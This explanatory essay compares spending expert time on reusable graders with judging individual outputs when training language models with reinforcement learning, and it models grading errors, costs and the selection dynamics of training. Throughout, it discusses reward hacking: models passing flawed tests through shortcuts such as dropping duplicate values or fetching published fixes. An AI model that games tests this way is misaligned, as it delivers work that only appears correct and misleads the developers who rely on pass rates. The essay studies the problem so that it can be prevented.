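# Written Tests or Case-by-Case Judgment: How Best to Use Scarce Experts in AI Training

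## Two ways to use an expert: writing a test or judging each answer

Developers usually train an AI language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. A few lines of code can score arithmetic, but for a diagnosis, a contract or a repair to a large piece of software, an expert in the field has to decide what counts as a good answer, and such experts have little time.

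An expert can write down what counts as success in a form that a computer can apply automatically to every attempt, such as a suite of software tests or an answer key. Alternatively, the expert can read attempts one at a time and judge each. A test takes effort to write only once and can then grade millions of attempts, but any mistake in it also affects millions of attempts. An expert who judges answers individually can review very few of them, but can object to problems that nobody thought to write down.

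### The training loop

Many current systems learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics. Each round of this procedure works as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, for example "write a function that sorts a list of numbers".
2. The model makes a group of G separate attempts at it. Each complete attempt is a rollout (many papers write "sample" or "response"). The model chooses its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. DeepSeek used 64 per question.
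3. A grader gives each rollout a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The grader is whatever assigns the reward in training, whether a program, another model or a person.
4. The program works out how each rollout did relative to its group, and adjusts the model so that rollouts above the group average become more likely and those below it less likely.

The number that drives the adjustment is the advantage. For rollout i with reward r_i,

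$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. If every rollout in the group passes, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The procedure also limits how much a single update can change the probability of any output, and it penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself.

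Because the advantage compares a rollout only with others for the same task, developers tend to run this method with far more rollouts per task than older methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek's training set held about 144,000 questions, so one pass through it at 64 rollouts each would require about 9.2 million grades, and a person could supply a small fraction of them at most.

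### Specifications, judgments and their errors

A specification is a written, reusable statement of what counts as success. It can be a test suite, an answer checker, or a rubric that a model applies. Its reuse count is the total number of rollouts it grades. A per-sample judgment is a person's decision about one output after looking at it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks every output against a specification and sets the reward.

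Any grader can err in two directions, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of such errors, give the standard notation. Let r\* be the reward that the designer intended and r̃ the reward that the grader actually gives. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Their rates are

$$\rho^{+} = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^{*} = 0), \qquad \rho^{-} = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^{*} = 1)$$

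An answer checker that compares text character by character produces a false negative when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". Whether a pass is a false positive depends on what the designer wanted. For example, a correct final answer reached through bad reasoning is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if they only wanted a correct answer.

Errors can also be random or systematic. A random error does not depend on any feature of the output, as when a tired reader ticks the wrong box. A systematic error recurs whenever the output has a certain feature. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can learn to produce the feature that triggers it, in which case training tends to make that feature more common.

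Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, treats it as a special case of the false positive. The paper distinguishes between passive false positives, which come from tests with poor coverage, and cases in which a model actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet. This distinction is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't affect the update in step 4, where both kinds of pass earn the same advantage.

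### A sorting test with one gap

Suppose an expert programmer writes the test for the sorting task. The test runs the model's function on a list and checks that the output is in ascending order and contains every value in the input. Any correct sort meets both conditions, but the test does not check how often each value appears.

A function could remove repeated values and then sort the rest. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3, which passes because the output is in order and contains every input value. The function will pass on every other list too. Adding a thousand more lists to the test would not help, because the conditions don't require the function to keep repeated values.

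Take a group of eight rollouts in which three functions sort correctly, two drop repeated values and three crash. The formula gives these advantages under the test as written, and under a grader that catches the dropped values:

| Rollouts | Reward from the test | Advantage | Reward from a correct grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that sort correctly | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Two that drop repeated values | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
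| Three that crash | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.77 |

With the gap, the update pushes the model towards dropping repeated values just as hard as towards sorting properly. The two false passes also raise the group average, which weakens the push towards the correct function.

A person who compared the output 1, 2, 3 with the input 3, 1, 3, 2 might well notice that a number was missing. But on a list without repeats the function gives the right answer, and on a list of a thousand entries few people would count. Reading the code would give them a better chance of finding the error. Still, anything they noticed would change the reward only for the rollouts they read.

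The expert can repair the test by adding one comparison. *Collection analysis for Horn clause programs* (2007), a paper on proving properties of programs automatically, gives the missing condition that a sort should not drop, duplicate or create elements. The input and output must therefore be equal as multisets, collections in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. Once the expert adds this comparison, it applies to every later rollout, just as the original mistake would have.

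Checking the program more rigorously does not close this kind of gap. The strictest grader for code is a proof checker, which accepts a program only with a formal proof that it meets its specification on every permitted input. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs and proofs for those that passed quality checks. They then read a small random sample of the successes for each programming language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications in these samples were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. The models sometimes met a weak specification with a trivial program and a valid proof. The share of weak specifications in the whole collection is probably lower than 9%, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and the samples included only solved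 tasks. A proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches what its author wanted.

### The reward model as stored judgment

Between the written test and the human reader stands the reward model: a model that developers fit to human judgments and then use to grade new outputs automatically. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the idea at scale because direct human scoring was, for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, prohibitively expensive. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. From these choices the researchers fitted a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour,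 on the assumption that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. The network then graded everything, while people saw less than 1% of what the system did. About 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. That is a good case for judgment over specification, since it is hard to write a formula for a backflip and easy to recognise one.

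An experiment in the same paper shows the drawback of turning judgment into a fixed grader. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The results were poor, even though the comparisons came from a program with access to the true score, which ruled out human error. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had seen only early behaviour, and it graded later behaviour badly. The researchers concluded that human feedback needs to be interwoven with training.

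Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for language models. Human labels are costly, so a large reward model played the part of the human, and smaller ones learned from its comparisons. As training pushed the language model towards a higher score from the small reward model, the score from the large one first rose and then fell. With d standing for the distance that the trained model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), the true score followed

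$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and on the data behind it. The authors also used this formula to estimate the value of fresh judgment. Split the distance d into k equal steps and fit a new reward model on new human feedback before each one. Every step then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k steps together come to d(α − β log d + β log k). Refreshing the judgments adds βd log k to the true score. This is a calculation, which they did not test in training, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. They expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

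How far can a fixed stock of judgments carry a model? In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a ceiling. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of log n. The law fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), though there too a large model stood in for the human annotators. Taken literally, the law implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion. The derivation assumes that the responses to compare are chosen before anyone knows which prompt the model will face, so the ceiling applies to judgment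 gathered in advance, not to an expert who looks at what the model is producing now.

In training, a reward model is similar to a test suite because both are fixed graders, and the model being trained can drift toward answers they wrongly reward. A test's mistakes come from gaps its author left, which another expert can find by reading it, whereas a reward model's mistakes come from what the fitting process inferred from examples, and finding them usually means trying outputs on it. Developers can refit a reward model as training proceeds, which keeps it current for a while. DeepSeek experimented with this because an old reward model may no longer be sufficient to supervise an improved model. The important distinction is between a fixed grader and fresh judgment, though many practical schemes fall somewhere between them.

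### What changes as tasks get harder

For sorting, a written test is clearly better, because one added line fixes it and paying an expert to read sorted lists would be wasteful. The better choice is less clear when the task is to redesign a database or plan a course of treatment. The Qwen Team argue that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. If so, a test for a longer, more open task will leave out more, and an expert judging the actual output has an advantage over one who must anticipate it. In their comparison of graders, unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover only a small part of what the user wants, while expert review is faithful and robust but cannot scale.

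That description of expert review is an assertion, and there is reason to doubt it for hard tasks. Long outputs take longer to read, and their faults may be hard to see. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. People judged its individual attempts, but they made systematic errors that training could exploit.

Harder tasks leave more gaps in a specification, and each gap is repeated every time the specification is reused. They also make judging each answer slower and less reliable. Given a fixed number of expert hours, does writing a specification or judging each answer produce a model that does more of what the expert wanted, and does that change as tasks grow more complex?

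## What a test costs per graded sample

Counting hours is the simplest way to compare the two uses of an expert. Suppose that writing a specification takes S hours and judging one sample takes j hours. A specification that grades N samples over its life costs S/N expert hours per sample, so it costs less than judging every sample when

$$\frac{S}{N} < j \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad N > \frac{S}{j}$$

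N is the reuse count. If a test takes ten hours to write and an expert could judge each output in six minutes, the test breaks even at 100 samples. The formula leaves out the cost of running the test, which is usually small compared with the cost of an expert's time. It also assumes that the test's grades are as good as the expert's.

When judgments are very quick, a test must replace many of them before it saves any time. At the backflip experiment's pace of four seconds per comparison, a test that took 40 hours to write would have to replace about 36,000 comparisons to break even. The experiment needed only about 900.

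Harder tasks raise both S and j. A test for a payment system takes longer to write than a test for a sorting function, but a payment system also takes longer to read. If both times grow tenfold, the break-even point does not change. On time alone, harder tasks favour case-by-case judgment only if S grows by a larger factor than j.

### One week of work, 320 samples

Mechanize, a company that builds software engineering tasks for AI developers, has published figures for both S and N. Each task includes a prompt and a grader that scores the model's work. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a post on the company's site, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a developer uses each task in five training runs, with 64 rollouts per run, which gives a reuse count of 64 × 5 = 320.

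On its hiring page, Mechanize estimates that a typical task takes one engineer roughly a week, and it treats 40 hours as a normal working week. Spread over 320 samples, that is 7.5 minutes of expert time per sample. If a reviewer could judge each attempt in three minutes, reviewing all 320 would take less than half as long as writing the test. At half an hour per attempt, it would take four times as long.

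The 7.5 minutes somewhat overstates the time spent on the grader, because the week includes thinking up the task, which somebody must do even if a person judges the results. If that took one of the five days, the grader alone would account for six minutes per sample.

Erdil and his co-authors focused mainly on the cost of computing. They expected a rollout to reach about 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) within a year, and they priced tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI then charged for output from its Grok 4 model. That makes $7.50 per rollout, $480 per run and $2,400 over five runs. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, which they considered typical in August 2025, the total over five runs is $480.

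The cost of rollouts doesn't affect the break-even point, since the developer pays it whoever does the grading, but it does affect how much the developer should spend on each task. Erdil and colleagues argue that good tasks and computing power are complements, so a developer who spends $2,400 on computing for a task that cost $100 to make wastes most of the $2,400. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it gains if developers accept the argument.

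A forum discussion the following month produced lower estimates. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, ryan_greenblatt (2025) guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 of them on a hard software task, for a total computing cost of $10 to $1,000. When a commenter pointed him to the Mechanize post, he replied that it probably overstated spending on the average task by a factor of ten or more, because many training tasks are smaller than the ones Mechanize describes and the price customers pay for tokens may be three times what the computing costs the developer. He also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on tasks as on the computing to train on them, because they can buy more computing far more easily than they can make more good tasks. He accepted that the gap between the two estimates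 is smaller for the hardest software tasks.

The two sides roughly agree on the reuse count, though their cost figures differ by a factor of ten or more. Mechanize's figure of 320 samples per task falls within the forum estimate of 100 to 1,000, so a few hundred is a reasonable working figure.

The week of labour is less typical. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell training tasks. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said $20,000 was possible but rare. At $100 an hour, the rate ryan_greenblatt uses for a decent software engineer, $200 would pay for 2 hours of work, $2,000 for 20 and $20,000 for 200. The true hours are probably lower, since the price also covers the seller's other costs and profit. The table shows how long a review of one sample can take before writing the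 test becomes cheaper.

| Hours to write the test | 64 samples (one run) | 320 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 minutes | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 40 | 38 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 200 | 3.1 hours | 38 minutes | 12 minutes |

If a test takes two hours to write, judging by hand saves expert time only if the expert can decide almost at a glance. If a test takes 200 hours to write and serves a single run, an expert could spend a whole morning judging each attempt and use about the same amount of time. A reviewer with 7.5 minutes per attempt can't read a 500,000-token record of a model's work, so they would have to judge the finished product, or part of it.

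The reuse count can fall or rise. One of the people Barber and Denain consulted suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so an easy task may be dropped early. But a seller can offer the same task to several developers. Two founders said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If four developers each used a task for 320 rollouts, the week of labour spent on it would come to 1.9 minutes per sample.

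### Graders that many tasks share

A grader can be reused millions of times, but only when many tasks share it. For example, a program that finds the final answer in a mathematics rollout and compares it with a key would grade 3.2 million samples if it were used on 10,000 problems with 320 rollouts each. If the program took 40 hours to write, that is 0.045 seconds per sample, faster than any person could judge one.

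Each problem still needs its own reference answer, though. Let T be the number of problems, n the number of rollouts per problem, and a the hours it takes to produce one reference answer. The expert time per sample is

$$\frac{S}{Tn} + \frac{a}{n}$$

Adding problems shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. If a reference answer takes 15 minutes, the second term is 2.8 seconds per sample, about sixty times the first. The 10,000 answers would take 2,500 hours and the checker 40. Textbook problems come with answers, so a, the time per reference answer, is almost zero. A new problem in an expert's own field may take days to solve, and then sharing the checker across problems saves very little of the total time.

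The same division appears in tasks that involve using software. According to Barber and Denain, one imitation of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds just one. They cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one person they consulted mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Over 300 tasks, these prices come to about $67 and $1,000 per task. But the copy only gives the model somewhere to work, and the person who writes a spreadsheet task must still supply a correct finished sheet for the grader to compare with the model's.

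Developers can also produce tasks in batches. ryan_greenblatt expected that the same labour would often yield many similar environments, and he guessed, very tentatively, that engineers need a few days to build a good new class of them. If three eight-hour days produced 100 tasks with 320 rollouts each, that would be 2.7 seconds of labour per sample.

Such savings reduce what the model can learn. Erdil and colleagues describe the choice between a few hand-made tasks and many generated ones as a trade-off between quality and quantity. At a fixed budget, making more tasks means that each one is less informative and covers a narrower range of work. They predicted that developers would move towards hand-made tasks. If that happens, each specification will take more hours to produce but will still be reused hundreds of times, so careful review of single answers will become more competitive on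 cost.

### Where the hours go

The first version of the test takes up little of the week. Mechanize tells applicants that coming up with an idea and an initial grader is usually the easy part, and that most of the effort goes into revising the grader until it is robust, fair and consistent. Its graders generally combine ordinary software tests with a rubric that a language model applies. The software tests are reliable, but the prompt has to specify details such as names and formats so that the tests can find what they check. The language model can handle more varied work but may grade the same work differently each time.

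Two of the company's examples show how a grader can reject good work. In one, the grader looked for a particular parameter name that the model had no way to determine. In the other, the prompt instructed the model to push its work to the main branch, the primary copy of the code. The model created its own copy of the project and pushed to the main branch there. The grader checked the original, found no change and gave a score of zero. Engineers find such false negatives by looking at what models did.

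False positives take at least as much work. The people Barber and Denain consulted named robustness against reward hacking more consistently than any other mark of quality. One described models that search for a published solution or look up later versions of the code, which already contain the fix. A founder said checking a grader against such behaviour takes "many many iterations". A task also needs to be possible, so if no rollout passes, a second person may have to solve it without seeing the answer.

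Much of this work is per-sample judgment. Mechanize expects every task to come with an explanation of why current models fail it, based on many sampled attempts, although its engineers use AI agents to help analyse them. Suppose that drafting the test takes w hours and that the expert also reads m attempts to find its mistakes. Then S = w + mj, and the break-even condition becomes

$$N > \frac{w}{j} + m$$

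With 20 hours of drafting and 40 attempts at half an hour each, the test takes 40 hours and starts to save time after 80 samples. The expert would have had to judge 40 of those samples anyway.

The interviews also cast some doubt on the idea that expert hours are what developers lack. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher worried about contractors who quietly use language models to do the work. S should therefore include the time spent checking the test's author, and j should include the time spent checking the reviewers.

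### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar choice for decades. A legislature can forbid driving above a stated speed, which is a rule, or forbid driving at an unreasonable speed, which is a standard that a court must interpret in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. A precise rule is therefore worth the effort for a law that governs the same kind of conduct thousands of times, but may not be for a law that covers rare and varied situations. The break-even formula expresses this tradeoff, with S as the extra cost of drafting a rule and j as the extra cost of each case under a standard.

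Kaplow also distinguishes when the law gets its content, before people act or afterwards, from how detailed it is. Rules and court reasoning can both be crude or elaborate. The same is true of graders, so comparing a week-long test suite with a ten-second glance measures the difference in effort as well as method. Legal writers call a rule overinclusive if it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive if it misses harmful conduct. In a grader, the equivalent errors are false negatives, which reject good work, and false positives, which accept bad work.

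*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. The parties can't foresee everything, some things are impossible to describe or verify, and past a certain point further drafting costs more than it is worth. The paper concludes that mistakes in a reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A test writer can therefore be right to stop while the test still has gaps. The paper also describes contracts that leave a question open on purpose, because the parties expect to know more later or a court can settle it. An expert who judges finished outputs does a job similar to the court's.

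A person who works under an incomplete contract fills many of the gaps without being told to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it would bring blame, a bill or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded on the same terms has no reason to avoid the vase. An employment contract can therefore be shorter than a grader for the same work.

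Measuring the easily measured part more precisely can also do harm. The economists Holmström and Milgrom, cited in the paper, argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward draws effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. By this reasoning, an extra hour spent on a test suite's speed checks could make a model's code worse if nothing in the suite measures whether people can maintain it. The break-even formula does not account for this harm, because the extra hour only raises S and the formula has no term for the quality of the grades.

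Neither analysis includes an optimiser that searches for gaps at the scale of training. Kaplow's account concerns people who work out what the law requires and then act. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closer. They argue that even ordinary AI systems will pursue the stated reward at the expense of what people wanted, and they call such systems "weakly strategic". But they don't assign a cost to each sample or estimate how often a gap comes up. Tax law is a better precedent, because taxpayers rearrange their affairs around the exact wording of a rule. A loophole that hardly anyone would have used by accident then becomes common, and legislators respond by adding vaguely worded anti-abuse provisions.

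### The same multiplier on cost and error

The number of wrong outputs that a grader passes also depends on the reuse count. If a share q of the rollouts are wrong and the grader accepts wrong outputs at the rate ρ⁺, the expected number of false passes is

$$N \, q \, \rho^{+}$$

If q is 80% and ρ⁺ is 5%, a test that grades 320 samples lets through about 13 wrong outputs, and a shared checker that grades 3.2 million lets through 128,000. These figures are for a constant ρ⁺, but training can raise it if the error is exploitable.

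An hour spent improving the grader also does more good when the grader is used on more samples. Cutting ρ⁺ by one percentage point prevents between two and three false passes in the small case and 25,600 in the large one. That is a reason to spend much more expert time on a shared checker than the break-even formula requires, even though the expert time per sample is already close to zero.

How far a mistake spreads depends on where it occurs. A wrong entry in the answer key affects the 320 rollouts for one problem, while a fault in the shared comparison code can affect all 10,000 problems. A flawed task sold to four developers enters the training of four models. A reviewer who passes a bad answer through inattention misgrades one rollout, and even a reviewer with a consistent blind spot can misgrade only the rollouts they have time to read.

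## Why training favours a fixed grading error

The formula N q ρ⁺ gives the number of false passes only while ρ⁺ stays constant. Random errors leave ρ⁺ constant and mostly slow training down, but an exploitable error raises ρ⁺ because each false pass makes the next one more likely.

### Random errors weaken the signal

A grader that makes only random errors accepts every wrong output with probability ρ⁺ and every right one with probability 1 − ρ⁻. With r\* equal to 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

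$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^{*}] = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\, r^{*}$$

Setting r\* to 0 leaves ρ⁺, and setting it to 1 leaves 1 − ρ⁻. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this relation. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the constant ρ⁺ drops out when training subtracts the group average. What remains is the slope,

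$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader that tosses a coin has J = 0. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.7, so a right output earns on average 0.7 more than a wrong one, instead of 1 more.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to Group Relative Policy Optimization. In the simplest version of their model, each output for a task is either right or wrong, and w is the share that is wrong. That share changes over time as

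$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. When J is above zero, the wrong share falls towards zero. At J = 0 it drifts without any trend. Below zero, the grader prefers wrong outputs and their share grows until nothing else is left. Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that random errors with a positive J affect the rate of learning but not its fate. At J = 0.5, they estimate, training needs roughly twice as many steps, so a developer can make up for a careless grader by buying more computing power.

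That conclusion is weaker on hard tasks. Under the equation, even with a perfect grader, learning is fastest when half the outputs are right, and about 23 times slower when 2% are right than when 20% are. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong outputs at random and rejects no right ones, J is 0.95 whatever the difficulty. But compared with a perfect grader, this error slows learning by 11% when 20% of outputs are right and by 48% when 2% are, because on the harder task the false passes outnumber the true ones and increase σ. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps therefore gets a worse model.

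Rad and colleagues find that when training also penalises drift from a reference model, the share of wrong answers no longer falls to zero. It settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves that point closer to the reference model. With this penalty, random grading errors do lower the final accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the output

Cai and colleagues state that the slope formula assumes the error rates are the same for every task and output. It also assumes that, given whether an output is right, the grader's mistake is independent of how the model came to produce it. They add that real checkers can break the first assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes a language-model judge more likely to accept an answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the rate of a systematic error can change during training,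 because the model may learn to trigger or avoid it.

Whether training removes a grading error or amplifies it depends on the error's direction. Suppose a checker rejects right answers written as decimals but accepts the same answers written as fractions. Fractions then earn more reward, so the model shifts to them and the false negatives disappear. The shift takes some training time, but it does lasting harm only if users wanted decimals or the model can't produce a right answer in any other form. When a false positive is exploitable, the outputs that trigger it become more common.

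J does not reveal this danger because it averages over all the wrong outputs the model currently produces. A test can reject 99% of them and still accept one rare kind almost every time.

### A shortcut that starts at 1%

Biologists describe natural selection with an equation in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. Rad and colleagues show that the same equation describes reinforcement learning when each update also carries a penalty for moving away from the current model. Let x be the share of attempts that use a shortcut, s the rate at which the shortcut passes the test, and h the pass rate of honest attempts. Then

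$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(s - \bar r) = x(1-x)(s-h), \qquad \bar r = xs + (1-x)h$$

and the odds of a shortcut, x/(1 − x), grow as e^((s − h)t). The unit of time depends on the learning rate.

Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and those passes are all correct. The shortcut never does the task but passes 95% of the time, and it starts at 1% of attempts. Its odds start at 1 to 99 and grow as e^(0.75t), so it reaches half of all attempts when e^(0.75t) = 99, at t ≈ 6.1.

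| Time | Shortcut's share | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are right | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4% | 23% | 19% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 17% | 33% | 17% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 48% | 56% | 10% | 0.49 |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 4% | 0.21 |

The model gets worse at the task even though J starts near its maximum and never falls below zero. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress, and an audit at time 0 would have found a false-positive rate of about 1%.

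This seems to contradict the result for positive J, but the two cases differ in what training can make more likely. In the two-type model, training can directly make right answers more likely. They always pass, which is better than 95%, so they would win in the end. On a difficult task, training can only make a method more likely, and honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time. Training therefore favours the shortcut, which has the higher average reward.

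The example leaves out that training also improves honest attempts. The shortcut stops growing once honest attempts pass more than 95% of the time. If the honest pass rate rose in a straight line from 20% to 95%, it would have to reach 95% within about 12 time units to keep the shortcut from reaching half of all attempts. A model that is learning quickly may therefore never adopt a shortcut that a model that has stopped improving would.

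Harder tasks favour the shortcut. If honest attempts pass only 2% of the time and the shortcut still passes 95%, the odds grow as e^(0.93t) and the shortcut reaches half at t of about 4.9. The change looks small because the gap between the pass rates was already large. Honest attempts also have less time to catch up, about 10 units in the same linear model, and they improve more slowly while successes are rare.

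Dividing by the standard deviation adds to this. In a group of 64 attempts that includes one shortcut, each pass has an advantage of about 1.9 if 13 honest attempts also pass. If no honest attempt passes, which becomes common at a 2% success rate, the shortcut is the only pass and its advantage is about 7.9.

How fast a strategy spreads depends on the training method. Without the penalty that ties each update to the current model, the equation in *Rate or Fate?* has a further factor of x(1 − x), so a rare strategy spreads much more slowly at first. A strategy that starts at 1% of attempts takes nearly half of its time to reach 50% just getting from 1% to 2%. Removing the penalty does not change whether the strategy grows or shrinks. A shortcut must also appear before training can reinforce it. If it makes up 1% of attempts, a group of 64 contains at least one about 47% of the time, and 320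 attempts contain at least one 96% of the time. A shortcut that never appears does no harm in training, however badly the test would grade it.

### The same attempts under a human judge

If a judge who accepts every right output and a random 5% of wrong ones replaces the test, honest attempts are accepted 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24% of the time. The shortcut is always wrong, so it is accepted 5% of the time. The odds of the model using it shrink as e^(−0.19t), halving about every 3.6 time units. The judge's J is 0.95, slightly lower than the flawed test's at the start, but training with the judge produces a much better model.

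The judge's advantage narrows on harder tasks. When honest attempts succeed 2% of the time, they earn an average reward of 6.9%, against 5% for the shortcut. Training still makes the shortcut less common, but ten times more slowly. Most of the reward for honest attempts comes from failures that the judge passes by mistake.

A judge with a blind spot can do worse. If the shortcut fools the judge 95% of the time, the equation is the same as for the flawed test, and the shortcut spreads as before. The shortcut grows whenever the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average honest attempt, which means more than 24% of the time on the easier task and 6.9% on the harder one. A judge fooled one time in ten would therefore suppress the shortcut on the easier task but let it spread slowly on the harder one.

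Adding judges removes random errors but not shared ones. Three judges who each independently accept 5% of wrong outputs would accept only 0.7% by majority vote. But if a particular wrong output fools each of them 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 65% of the time, and with more judges the figure approaches 100%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that a larger panel lowers the share of accepted outputs that are right if it multiplies the number of wrong outputs accepted by a larger factor than the number of right ones. A third of the wrong mathematics answers that Iyengar analysed fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models carry about as much information as two independent votes. These measurements come from models, and human experts may share fewer errors or different ones.

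An expert can rarely read every attempt. If the expert replaces the flawed test's grade on a random fraction c of attempts, the shortcut earns 0.95 − 0.90c on average and honest attempts earn 0.20 + 0.04c. These are equal when c is about 0.80, so the expert would have to read four attempts in five to stop the shortcut from growing, and 98% of them on the harder task. A heavier penalty reduces the reading needed. If the expert can tell a shortcut from an honest mistake and gives each shortcut caught a reward of −10, reading about 7% of attempts is enough on the first task and 9% on the second. An expert who instead repairs the test needs to notice the shortcut only once.

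### How many accepted outputs are right

Selection describes how the mix of outputs changes. For a fixed mix, the share of accepted outputs that are right depends on the share p that are right before grading and on the false-positive rate, written f here:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The numerator counts the right outputs, all of which pass, and the denominator adds the wrong ones that also pass. If the grader also rejects some right outputs, the term p becomes τp, where τ is the share of right outputs it accepts. Halving τ lowers purity as much as doubling f.

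| Right before grading | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

With f at 5%, purity falls from 83% when the model is right 20% of the time to 29% when it is right 2% of the time. To keep purity at 83% on the harder task, the grader would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.4%. The formula applies to both tests and people. An expert who wrongly accepts one bad output in twenty grades acceptably on a moderate task but poorly on a very hard one, even at the same error rate.

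Purity also limits what a developer can gain without any training, by drawing attempts from a model until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that more attempts can't push accuracy above the probability that a passing output is right. Iyengar gives the exact curve. With s = p + (1 − p)f as the chance that one attempt passes, the chance of ending with a right output after at most N attempts is

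$$\text{purity} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

With p = 2% and f = 5%, ten attempts give 15% and a hundred give 29%, and further attempts add almost nothing. With a perfect grader, a hundred attempts would give 87%.

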